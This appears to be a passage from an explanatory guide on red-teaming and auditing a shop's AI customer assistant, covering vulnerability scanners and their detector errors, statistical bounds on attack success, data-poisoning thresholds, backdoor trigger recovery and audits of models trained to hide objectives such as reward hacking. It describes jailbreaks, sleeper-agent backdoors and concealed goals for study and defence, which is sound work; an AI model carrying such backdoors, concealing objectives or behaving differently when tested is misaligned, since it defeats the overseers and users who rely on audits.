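The shop's first scan could cover five threat modes and a set of legitimate requests. The numbers are illustrative.

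| What to test | Entry point | Prompts | Repetitions | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper refund through a false email | Test inbox | 20 | 10 | The payment log shows a refund |
| Improper refund after a customer argues | Chat, five turns | 10 | 10 | The payment log shows a refund |
| Disclosure of another customer's data | Chat | 20 | 10 | A reply contains a planted address |
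| Invented returns policy | Chat | 30 | 5 | The answer contradicts the written policy |
| Help with a scam message | Chat | 20 | 5 | The reply contains a usable message |
| Legitimate requests | Chat and test inbox | 20 | 10 | The assistant completes the request correctly |

Success in the last row is desirable, so the shop should report it separately. Without that row, a change that makes the assistant refuse every refund would look like an improvement.

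The shop can try more wordings to find out whether any version of an attack works, and repeat each wording more times to measure how often it works. Ten repetitions are only a starting point, because a wording that succeeds one time in twenty has about a 60% chance of failing all ten.

The plan comes to 950 runs. The 100 arguments contain five messages each, so the assistant receives 1,350 messages in total. A rough cost is

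cost = *m* × *c* × (*i* × *pᵢ* + *o* × *pₒ*)

where *m* is the number of messages, *c* is the average number of model calls per message, *i* and *o* are the input and output tokens per call, and *pᵢ* and *pₒ* are their prices. Suppose each message needs three calls, each with 3,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the scan would cost about $55. Detectors that use a language model would add a little. The expensive part is the staff time needed to build the test copy and read the results.

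Besides the details needed for a register entry, the scan record should include the exact versions of the test data, the scanner and any model that judges the replies. If the shop upgrades garak and changes its system prompt on the same day, it won't know which change affected the score. Running the old and new versions of garak once each on the same assistant would show how much of the difference came from the upgrade.

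Derczynski and colleagues warn that garak can affect live systems and that testers should use it only with proper authorisation. Before starting, the shop should get written permission from its provider that specifies the account, the dates and the kinds of attack. A separate account for testing is sensible, because if an automatic abuse system suspends it, the live assistant will keep working. Staff who review the outputs should know in advance that some may be offensive.

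The shop should rerun the plan after each change to the model, system prompt, tools or filters. For small edits, it could run only the prompts that have succeeded before and the legitimate requests. Promptfoo can run these tests automatically whenever a developer changes the code. Running the same short set weekly would help catch changes the provider doesn't announce.

### How scans go wrong

The tester may scan the wrong layer by copying the provider's API address into the configuration instead of the test application's. The scan then runs without errors, but on a model with no tools. The clearest sign of this mistake is that the application's logs contain none of the prompts. Another sign is that the replies never mention the shop.

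A filter can make a weak model look robust. If the filter blocks a prompt before it reaches the model, the scan measures only the filter. Many identical refusals suggest that this is happening, especially if they arrive unusually fast or the provider's usage record shows fewer calls than the number of prompts sent. Derczynski and colleagues couldn't get full results for Cohere, a model provider, because its API rejected the toxic prompts that atkgen generated. They could see those rejections, but if a service returns a polite refusal instead, a tester could easily credit the model. Testers can fix this by repeating the scan on a test copy with the filter off.

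Expired sessions cause a similar error. Suppose the scanner's login expires after an hour and every later reply is a request to sign in. Those replies contain no customer's address, so the detector counts them as passes. The attack success rate then drops to zero at a particular time, and legitimate requests start failing at the same moment. Some tools make this mistake easier to make. Strands Agents' *Reading the report*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, warns that an attack that ends in an error always has "passed" set to true, so testers should read a separate field for the outcome. Garak keeps a separate count of outputs it can't score, but a sign-in page is ordinary text and may not be included.

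A detector may wrongly pass or wrongly fail an empty reply, depending on what it looks for. garak includes a dummy target that always returns an empty reply. This target fails tests that expect the model to contradict a false claim, but it would pass a search for offensive words. Running each new probe against the dummy target before a real scan would show the shop how its detectors treat a missing answer.

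Cached replies can also spoil a rerun. To save money, a tool may reuse a stored reply when it sees a prompt again, so the shop would be scoring last month's assistant. The signs are replies that all match the earlier run word for word and a run that finishes implausibly fast. In its instructions for moving to Promptfoo, OpenAI turns the cache off for this kind of fresh run.

The probes may have been in a model's training data. The conversations behind atkgen come from a public Anthropic dataset that developers have used to make models safer, and Derczynski and colleagues warn that many targets have probably been trained on it. A low success rate may mean only that the model has learned to handle those particular examples. The shop can check by writing new versions of the same attacks and keeping them private. If the private versions succeed where the published ones fail, the score from the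 published probes makes the model look safer than it is.

Probes also go out of date as attackers adopt new methods. A long series of clean scans is a sign of this when the newest probe is older than the latest attacks in public registers. To check that the old probes still work, the shop can run them on an earlier model that was vulnerable to them. If they succeed, the shop should keep them to catch old faults that return, and add probes for newer attacks. If they fail, something in the probe, the detector or the connection has probably broken.

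## Deciding whether a probe succeeded and how often

When the shop's scan finishes, someone has to decide which attempts succeeded. For *N* attempts, the attack success rate is

ASR = (1/*N*) × Σ *D*(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*)

where *xᵢ* is the prompt in attempt *i*, *yᵢ* is the target's response, and *D* is the detector, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The rate therefore depends on the detector as well as the target. Suppose the shop asks its AI assistant 100 times to write a scam message. A detector that looks for refusal phrases and counts every other reply as a success might report 40%. Someone who reads the replies and asks whether each would fool anybody might count only 12.

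### Pattern matching and language-model judges

A pattern-matching detector searches a response for particular words or characters. It takes almost no compute to run, it always gives the same verdict on the same response, and a developer can see exactly which rule produced the verdict. It works well when a successful probe leaves a definite trace, such as a planted address in the response.

String matching works badly when success depends on meaning. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman et al., 2024) describes a detector that treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, and so misclassified a reply stating that the model was willing to produce unethical content. Another detector missed a successful jailbreak because it required a colon after a character's name and the model had left it out.

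A language-model judge is a second model that reads the response and decides whether the attack succeeded, usually from written criteria. It can recognise a refusal in any wording, but it can misapply the criteria. In one of Brokman and colleagues' examples, an attack asked for two answers to the same question, one standard and one unrestricted. The target model refused in the first and gave the harmful information in the second. The judge mentioned the harmful information in its explanation but classed the whole response as safe because part of it was a refusal.

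Judges can also mark a safe response as a failure. Giskard can have a model write the safety requirements that the judge applies to the target. In one test, these required the target to give users a way to report problems, so the judge failed a target that had simply refused to help hack a school's computers. Asking the judge to explain each verdict makes such mistakes easier to find, although the explanation may not reflect how the judge reached its decision.

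### How often detectors are wrong

Brokman and colleagues ran four scanners (garak, Giskard, PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval) against four models (Llama 3, Command R, GPT-4o and Mistral Small). They labelled 1,045 responses by hand and compared the labels with the scanners' verdicts. Garak had the worst result, misclassifying up to 37% of responses in one category. The language-model judges in PyRIT and Giskard were the most reliable overall.

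Some reported success rates were very imprecise. CyberSecEval's code-generation tests succeeded against Command R 10% of the time, with a 19-percentage-point margin of error, so the true rate could have been zero. Brokman and colleagues also left out hard-to-classify responses, which probably made the detectors look better than they would in a real scan. The figures describe software from late 2024, and all four scanners have changed since.

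Two of the same researchers worked on *When Scanners Lie*, which examined a newer version of garak, 0.13.2, in March 2026. The team ran 25 categories of attack against Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini and collected about 23,000 responses. They scored each response twice, once with garak's default detectors, which mostly match patterns, and once with a judge based on Grok 4.1. Because the responses were identical, any disagreement came from the scoring methods.

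The default detectors and the Grok judge disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six of those. A third model, GPT-5.2, then independently labeled responses in the 22 categories. Against those labels, the default detectors averaged 72% accuracy and the Grok judge 89%.

| Category | What the probes try to get the model to do | Default detector | Grok 4.1 judge |
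|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | Go along with a false claim | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen | Write malicious software | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Divergence | Repeat a word until it drifts into other text | 37.0% | 100.0% |
| Topic | Discuss a controversial subject | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| ANSI Escape | Output codes that control a terminal | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| AV Spam Scanning | Output test strings that security filters recognise | 100.0% | 97.8% |
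| Leak Replay | Complete passages from its training data | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| TAP | Comply with a jailbreak that another model has refined | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| All 22 categories | | 72.4% | 89.3% |

A few very poor detectors account for much of the gap. On Misleading, the default detector was wrong so often that reversing its verdicts would have made it 98% accurate. Without Misleading, MalwareGen and Divergence, the averages would be about 81% and 88%.

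The default detectors did better in four categories: ANSI Escape, AV Spam Scanning, Leak Replay and TAP. At least two of these require finding exact text, which suits pattern matching. In the Topic category, neither detector did much better than chance. The team suggests that when both do badly, the definition of success may be ambiguous and the probe may need rewriting.

A scan with the default detectors cost between $14 and $15, and using the Grok judge for all 22 categories added $5.25. But replacing only the few detectors with the most room for improvement raised average accuracy to 81.9% for 15 cents. Replacing another group raised it to 88.6% for $1.66. Latent Injection, whose probes hide instructions in other text, used nearly half of the judge's input tokens, but accuracy in that category rose by only two points. A majority vote among Grok 4.1, GPT-4o and Phi-4 was slightly less accurate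 than Grok alone.

These accuracy figures depend on GPT-5.2's labels being correct. The study's first author checked 200 of them and agreed with 93%. That is about eight responses per category, too few to show whether the labels are reliable in any one category. If GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 tend to make the same mistakes, the judge's 89% overstates its accuracy. The 0.3-point difference on ANSI Escape is far too small to matter. The evidence that garak's default detectors were often wrong is much stronger, because some of the gaps are very large.

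The shop can check the payment log to see whether the false email led to a refund, without using a judge. It needs a judge to detect invented returns policies and scam messages because they can be worded in any way.

### Correcting for a detector's errors

If the shop knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it can estimate the true success rate from the reported one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the relationship. Let *α* be the true success rate, *s* the share of real successes that the judge catches, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly flags. On average, the reported rate *r* will be

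*r* = *s* × *α* + *f* × (1 − *α*)

Solving for the true rate gives

*α* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

or, if *c* = 1 − *f* is the share of failures that the judge classifies correctly,

*α* = (*r* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 15% of the assistant's answers as inventing a returns policy, and that the judge catches 80% of real inventions and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers. The estimated true rate is (0.15 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1), or about 7.1%, less than half the reported rate.

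Of 1,000 answers, about 71 would contain an invented policy, and the judge would flag 57 of them. It would also flag 93 of the 929 correct answers, so most of the 150 flagged answers would be false alarms. Rereading the flagged answers would remove the false alarms but not find the 14 invented policies that the judge missed, so the shop should also read a random sample of the unflagged answers.

The correction is sensitive to errors in *s* and *f*. If the shop estimated the 10% by labelling 100 correct answers and finding 10 wrongly flagged, the 95% confidence interval for *f* would be about 5% to 18%. The corrected rate would be about 13% if *f* were 5% and negative if *f* were 18%. A negative rate means only that false alarms could account for all the flags. A judge is useless if its *s* and *f* are nearly equal, because it flags successes and failures at about the same rate.

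The shop should label answers from its own assistant rather than rely on the judge's published accuracy, because a judge's accuracy may vary between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier research in which two judges often misclassified a safe behaviour particular to Claude 2.1 as harmful compliance, but rarely made this error with other models.

### How much a clean scan rules out

Even with a perfect detector, a small scan can miss a rare failure. Suppose the shop makes 100 independent attempts and none obtains a refund. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%. So at 95% confidence, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%.

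The upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean attempts. It takes about 300 clean attempts to lower the limit to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

When some attempts succeed, testers can use the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate exact confidence limits on the true success rate from the number of successes and attempts. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies this method to the judge. It counts how many attacks the judge missed in a labeled sample and calculates an upper limit on the true miss rate. A judge that misses none of 100 labeled attacks could still miss about 3% of similar ones.

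That limit is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. The shop's clean scan can't rule out a success rate of 1%, and at that rate the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

### When attempts are not independent

The calculations above assume that, once the overall success rate is known, one attempt's result doesn't help predict the next. Repeating the same prompt often breaks this assumption. At temperature 0, the assistant may give nearly the same reply every time, so 100 repetitions provide little more information than one.

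The invented register entry for the refund fault recorded 10 refunds in 200 attempts, with 20 wordings tried 10 times each. If the shop treats all 200 attempts as independent, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 2% to 9%. But six of the refunds came from one wording, so the results are clustered. If the other four came from four different wordings, then 5 of the 20 wordings worked at least once. If the 20 are a random sample of possible wordings, the 95% interval for the share that would work at least once in ten tries is about 9% to 49%. This interval is based on only 20 observations, and it doesn't estimate how often a single attempt works. The shop's staff also wrote the wordings themselves, so they weren't a random sample, and a fraudster might think of others.

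Clustering also changes what repeated attempts can achieve. Suppose one wording in 100 always works and the others never do, so the average success rate is 1%. A fraudster who sends each of the 100 wordings once is certain to get a refund, while one who picks a wording at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance.

Independence can fail for other reasons. An attacker may learn from each failure and improve the next attempt, which makes success more likely than the formula predicts. Blocking a sender after three suspicious emails makes success less likely. If the provider changes the model halfway through a scan, the later results may all shift together.

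### Forecasting rare behaviours

A deployed assistant may receive far more messages than any scan can send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to estimate the risk from a large number of prompts by testing a small number.

One prompt may have a 0.001% chance of producing a harmful answer and another a 1% chance, but a single test of each would probably show two refusals. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They can estimate it by sampling many responses to the same prompt. If the output of interest is a specific sentence, they can calculate its probability directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each token.

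They then convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the highest-scoring prompts, the score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of how rare such prompts are. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to prompts too rare to appear in the test set.

Suppose the shop tests 1,000 emails. The top 1% each have at least a 0.1% chance of obtaining a refund, and the top 0.1% have at least a 1% chance. As the emails become ten times rarer, −log *p* (natural log) falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If that pattern continues, the best email in 10,000 would have about a 5% chance of success, and the best in 100,000 about 13%. The shop is extrapolating from emails that may all have failed when it sent each one once.

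The forecast can also cover many prompts with different chances of success. If *n* prompts each receive one response, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*)…(1 − *pₙ*)

This chance can be high even if no single prompt works often.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 model-generated prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for spotting a serious risk, but a forecast of 1% would count as accurate if the true value were anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Across all the test sizes, the method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

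Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, rather than any useful answer. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each prompt and checked for a keyword. The forecasts of whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50% were correct 75% of the time.

The method assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so it doesn't account for attackers who adapt. The researchers checked it only up to about a thousand times the size of the test set. Fitting a line to ten points also makes the forecast sensitive to which prompts happened to be in the test. Running 1,000 emails 100 times each would also cost the shop about $4,000 at the prices assumed in the scan plan.

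Ordinary sampling from a well-trained model usually produces no harmful outputs, so the lower limit it gives on the probability of harm is zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that steers the model towards harmful outputs while it generates text, then uses the results to calculate a lower limit that is higher but still mathematically valid. This limit can show that a model is at least somewhat dangerous, but not that it is safe.

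### Bounds for whole conversations

Each reply in a conversation depends on what came before, so the turns aren't independent. One solution is to treat the whole conversation as a single attempt. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) do this for chemical, biological and cybercrime risks in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, and count a conversation as a success for the attacker if any reply reveals the harmful information.

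For each of 68 harmful goals, they prepared 100 related but less obviously harmful questions and linked those with similar meanings. They then used four rules to generate conversations:

- choosing questions at random and sometimes adding a jailbreak
- following links between similar questions
- following links to a final question close to the harmful goal
- moving closer to the goal after an answer and further away after a refusal

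They drew 50 independent conversations for each goal and rule, had GPT-4o judge the replies, and calculated 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals. For Amazon's Nova Premier, the typical interval for cybercrime under the random rule was 0% to 7.1%, which corresponds to no successes in 50 conversations. The upper limit is higher than the 6% given by the 3/*n* approximation because these intervals split the 5% chance of error between the two limits. For DeepSeek-R1, the typical interval was 72.1% to 93.5%.

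Wang and colleagues call these results certification, but the guarantee applies only to conversations drawn by the chosen rule. For Claude Sonnet 4, the typical cybercrime interval was 2.8% to 20.5% under the random rule and 19.5% to 46.7% when the conversation ended close to the harmful goal. An attacker could choose a conversation that none of the four rules would draw. The intervals are also based on GPT-4o's verdicts and don't account for its mistakes.

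Multiplying a single-turn safety guarantee over a conversation gives a weaker guarantee the longer the conversation runs. If the assistant has at least a 99% chance of staying safe on each turn, whatever has come before, the guarantee is only about 90% for ten turns and about 37% for 100. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to improve on this by grouping similar conversation states and modelling how safety changes from turn to turn.

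The shop could apply Wang and colleagues' basic approach to customers who argue about refunds. It would write rules for generating realistic arguments, sample conversations independently, and count each complete conversation once. If none of 100 conversations led to an improper refund, the upper limit on the rate of improper refunds would be about 3% for arguments generated by those rules.

### When two success rates can be compared

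Suppose probes succeed 5% of the time against one model and 10% against another. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing these rates is meaningful only under two conditions. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, which they call conceptual coherence, and each must measure its quantity accurately, which they call measurement validity. If either condition fails, a large sample doesn't make the comparison meaningful.

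A 2023 study by Huang and colleagues reported that a jailbreak method called Generation Exploitation succeeded 89% of the time and an older one, GCG, 31%. But the first figure came from generating 392 responses to each request and using a scoring model to pick the most harmful, while the second came from a single response to each request. A prompt with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The study therefore did not show that the newer method was better.

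Repeating a plain request many times can succeed almost as often as an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to a Llama 2 model. They sampled 50 responses to each at a very high temperature and counted a request as successful if any response complied. The success rate was 83%, compared with 88% for the best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model, though the two studies used different judges.

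Some of the requests weren't harmful, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests that were meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly within the rules. A model that answered the last two would get a worse score without breaking any rule.

The choice of judge can also reverse which system appears more vulnerable. In results cited from another study, a rule-based judge gave an attack a 24% success rate against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. Even a judge that is equally accurate on both systems can distort the comparison, because it may make different kinds of mistake on each. In a constructed example, an attack succeeds half the time against each of two systems, but a judge that is 80% accurate on both reports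 success rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other.

To compare two models, the shop should use the same prompts, settings and number of attempts for both, and count successes in the same way. It should check the judge's accuracy on each model separately by labeling a sample of that model's responses. It should also compare the results for each wording of the email, because a difference that comes from one wording is weak evidence about the others. None of this is needed to show that a vulnerability exists, since one verified refund is enough.

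### What a scan report must state

A success rate means little without the conditions that produced it. For the false email, using the same invented figures, the shop's report could include the following:

| What to state | The shop's refund test |
|---|---|
| Target | The whole application in a test copy, with the model version, system prompt version and settings |
| Assumed attacker | A stranger who can email the shop but can't see its internal systems |
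| Prompts | 20 wordings written by staff before the test; none selected because it had already worked |
| Attempts | 10 for each wording, with the test copy reset each time |
| What counts as success | A refund in the payment log for an order outside the returns policy |
| Detector | An automatic search of the log, with its version and the results of a check by hand |
| Unscored attempts | None; any errors or missing logs would appear here and not among the failures |
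| Result per attempt | 10 of 200, or 5% |
| Result per wording | 5 of 20 worked at least once; the most successful worked 6 times in 10 |
| Uncertainty | About 9% to 49% of similar wordings would work at least once in ten tries, if the 20 are representative |

If a test uses a language-model judge, the report should also name the judge model and include its instructions. It should give how many responses people labelled, the judge's rate of each kind of error on this target, and both the reported and corrected success rates. Keeping every prompt, response and verdict would let someone recalculate the result later with a better detector. A new detector can't correct for evaluation awareness, in which the model recognises the test and behaves differently, so the report should describe how closely the test copy resembled the live assistant.

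## Testing for behaviour that someone built in

A scan of ordinary conversations will usually miss a planted behaviour that needs a particular trigger, so testers need other methods. The origin grid lists both backdoors and covert product promotion as deliberately designed, but testers have to look for them in different places.

### Three places to put a behaviour

Someone can train a behaviour into a model's weights or write it into the system prompt. A company can also make a product decision that favours itself over its users and carry it out through training, a prompt or ordinary code, so the best evidence of that decision is often in the company's own records.

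| Where | Example at the shop | Who can inspect it directly | What everyone else can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and weights | A certain phrase gets any refund approved | The model's developer; if the weights are public, anyone can inspect those, but usually not the training data | Send inputs and look for odd replies |
| System prompt | An employee adds an instruction to praise the shop's own kettles | The shop | Compare the assistant's answers with the bare model's |
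| Product decisions | Managers want customers to give up on valid refund claims | The managers, and an auditor or regulator with legal access to the shop's records | Measure how often customers with valid claims get their money |

### How little poisoned data a backdoor needs

Data poisoning means adding examples to a model's training data to change what it learns. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) recounts how Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoored "sleeper agents" in 2024 and found that standard safety training did not remove the backdoors. Hubinger's team controlled the training, but an outsider could put poisoned documents on the public web and hope that a developer collects them.

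Earlier studies assumed that an outsider would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than the percentage. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights), giving larger models proportionally more data. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase.

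The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model. They taught a Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests, even when they contained a similar-looking phrase. A scan with ordinary harmful requests would therefore have found nothing unusual.

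A fraudster would gain little from gibberish, however, and a backdoor that gets an assistant to call a refund function correctly might need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the initial training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. The result shows that poisoning a large model may take fewer poisoned documents than researchers had thought, but it does not show that 250 web pages are enough to plant a working refund backdoor in a commercial model.

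The shop would face a more direct risk if it fine-tuned a model on its customers' messages, because a fraudster could write a few hundred of them. The fraudster would control only the customer's side of each conversation, so the shop could reduce the risk by checking the replies before training on them.

### Recovering a trigger from the weights

A tester can't try every possible phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, narrow the search by exploiting the fact that language models memorise some of their training data. The backdoored models in their experiments reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. Their scanner works in four steps:

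1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no message after it. The model fills the gap with text that often resembles its training examples. The scanner does this with 510 combinations of settings to get varied outputs.
2. It groups similar outputs and looks for character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping sequences and keeps those from the largest group.
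3. It cuts these fragments into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more prompts and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's behaviour.

The score for a candidate *x* is an average over the ordinary prompts *p*:

*L*(*x*) = average of [*γ* × *A*(*x*, *p*) + *δ* × *H*(*x*, *p*) + *ζ* × *D*(*x*, *p*)]

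A lower score is more suspicious. *A* measures how much the model attends to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. *A* tends to be low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately. *H* is mainly the entropy of the output, or how uncertain the model is about each next token, and it falls when a trigger forces a particular reply. *D* is based on the probability of the model's usual reply, which also falls when a trigger changes the behaviour. The Greek letters are weights that the tester chooses.

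The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models whose trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence and five of the six whose trigger produced insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. The scanner often succeeded without recovering the exact trigger, because part of a trigger can be enough to activate the backdoor. For one Llama model, it found only the last five characters of the trigger, which still produced the planted sentence every time. When it missed a fixed-sentence backdoor, either the second step had failed to isolate the trigger or the trigger had not scored among the top ten candidates.

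These are good results, but the test conditions favoured the scanner. Half of the examples used to plant each backdoor contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. The experiments don't show whether the scanner would find a trigger that appeared in 250 documents among billions of tokens.

The first two steps of Bullwinkel and colleagues' method need no knowledge of the planted behaviour. The researchers say this of the whole method, but the last step needs some way to measure a change in behaviour. They used one measure for repeated replies and another for insecure code, and weighted the score differently for each. To find a backdoor that approves refunds, a tester would probably have to add a measure that counts calls to the refund function.

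The method also assumes that the trigger is a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose backdoor responds to users who express an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 outputs the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. The test tried only the idea behind the first step, with a single group of settings, so it doesn't establish how often the full scanner would fail. But it suggests that a trigger based on a subject or tone is much harder to recover than a fixed string.

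The shop can't use the scanner on its rented model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner needs the model files and doesn't work through an API. The shop could ask its provider to run a similar check, or run one itself if it switched to a model with public weights. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

### What an alarm means when tampering is rare

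Most alarms can be false even when a test is quite accurate. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a test catches 90% of backdoored models but wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. For 100,000 models, the results would on average be:

| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, would be correct. The general formula is

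share of correct alarms = *s* × *b* / [*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)]

where *b* is the share of models with a backdoor, *s* is the share of those that the test catches, and *f* is the share of clean models that it wrongly flags.

These rates are invented, and nobody knows how many published models have backdoors. The false alarm rate of Microsoft's scanner is also uncertain. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but its true rate could still be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. At that rate, if 1 model in 1,000 had a backdoor, fewer than 1% of the scanner's alarms would be correct.

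A second test can help a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's. If it had the same error rates as the first, 81 backdoored models and about 10 clean ones would fail both tests, so about 89% of the models that failed both would have a backdoor. Running the same scanner again wouldn't give this result, because it would probably repeat many of its mistakes.

Trigger recovery has an advantage here over a test that returns only a probability, because it gives the tester a phrase to try. If an odd string makes the model answer every new question with the same insult, there is little doubt that something is wrong. The result is harder to interpret if the string causes only a modest rise in insecure code.

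### What the undetectability theorem covers

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors can go undetected by any practical test of the finished model. The proofs use the standard cryptographic assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under their assumptions, detecting backdoors in classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) is impossible. Their first result is that a malicious person who trains a model can turn it into a backdoored version that nobody with only black-box access can feasibly distinguish from the original. The second result is stronger but applies only to certain algorithms that learn from randomly chosen features. For these, the backdoor can remain undetectable even to someone who has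 the weights and training data, and the attacker needs to control only the random numbers used in training.

No test is therefore guaranteed to find every backdoor, but some backdoors can be detected. Microsoft's scanner found most of those in the company's own experiments. The white-box result also doesn't cover the way developers train large language models. The attacker in the theorem controls the training, so the proof doesn't apply to someone who only leaves poisoned documents on the web.

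The black-box result is more relevant to the shop, which has only black-box access. If the model's developer were malicious and skilled enough, more probes might never reveal the backdoor. The shop would have to limit what the assistant can do and rely on evidence about who trained the model and who handled the files.

### Hidden objectives

A planted behaviour can be a concealed goal or preference that affects many of a model's answers, with no secret phrase needed to trigger it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which four teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. The researchers had trained the model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in how training rewards answers, known as reward hacking, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

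The game shows that people can sometimes uncover an objective that a model conceals. But it involved one model and four teams, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI investigator so they could repeat the exercise thousands of times and compare tools.

The researchers planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all. They planted the behaviour in half of the models with example conversations, and in the other half with invented documents that described the model behaving that way. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

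The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and write its system prompt. In most configurations it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations for each combination of target and tool.

| Extra tool | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
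| Text completion, in batches | The target continues plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, in batches | The target writes the user's message instead of its own reply | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | The tester writes the first words of the target's reply | 51.6% |
| Petri | Another program supplies records of longer test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tester alters the target's internal activity to encourage honest replies | 22.3% |

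For the three batch tools, a helper model wrote a varied set of inputs and ran them all at once. When the investigator had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator often didn't use them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never used it.

User sampling was especially useful for the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this bias, because the investigator had no reason to claim that it worked at Anthropic. When the target had to write the user's turns, it produced users who made that claim. The investigator then compared how the target treated people from different companies. With user sampling, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Microsoft's scanner similarly gets a model to fill in a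 user's message.

White-box tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger training against confession. Honesty steering did particularly badly because targets often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them. These results are weak evidence against white-box access in general, because the tools were hard to use and a more capable investigator might get more out of them.

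Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stronger training. On the latter models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A tool that performs well on one kind of planted behaviour may therefore fail on a commercial model, where nobody knows what the training was like.

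AuditBench also doesn't measure false alarms, because every target had a planted behaviour. The investigator knew there was something to find, and an investigator required to name ten suspicions would name ten for a clean model too.

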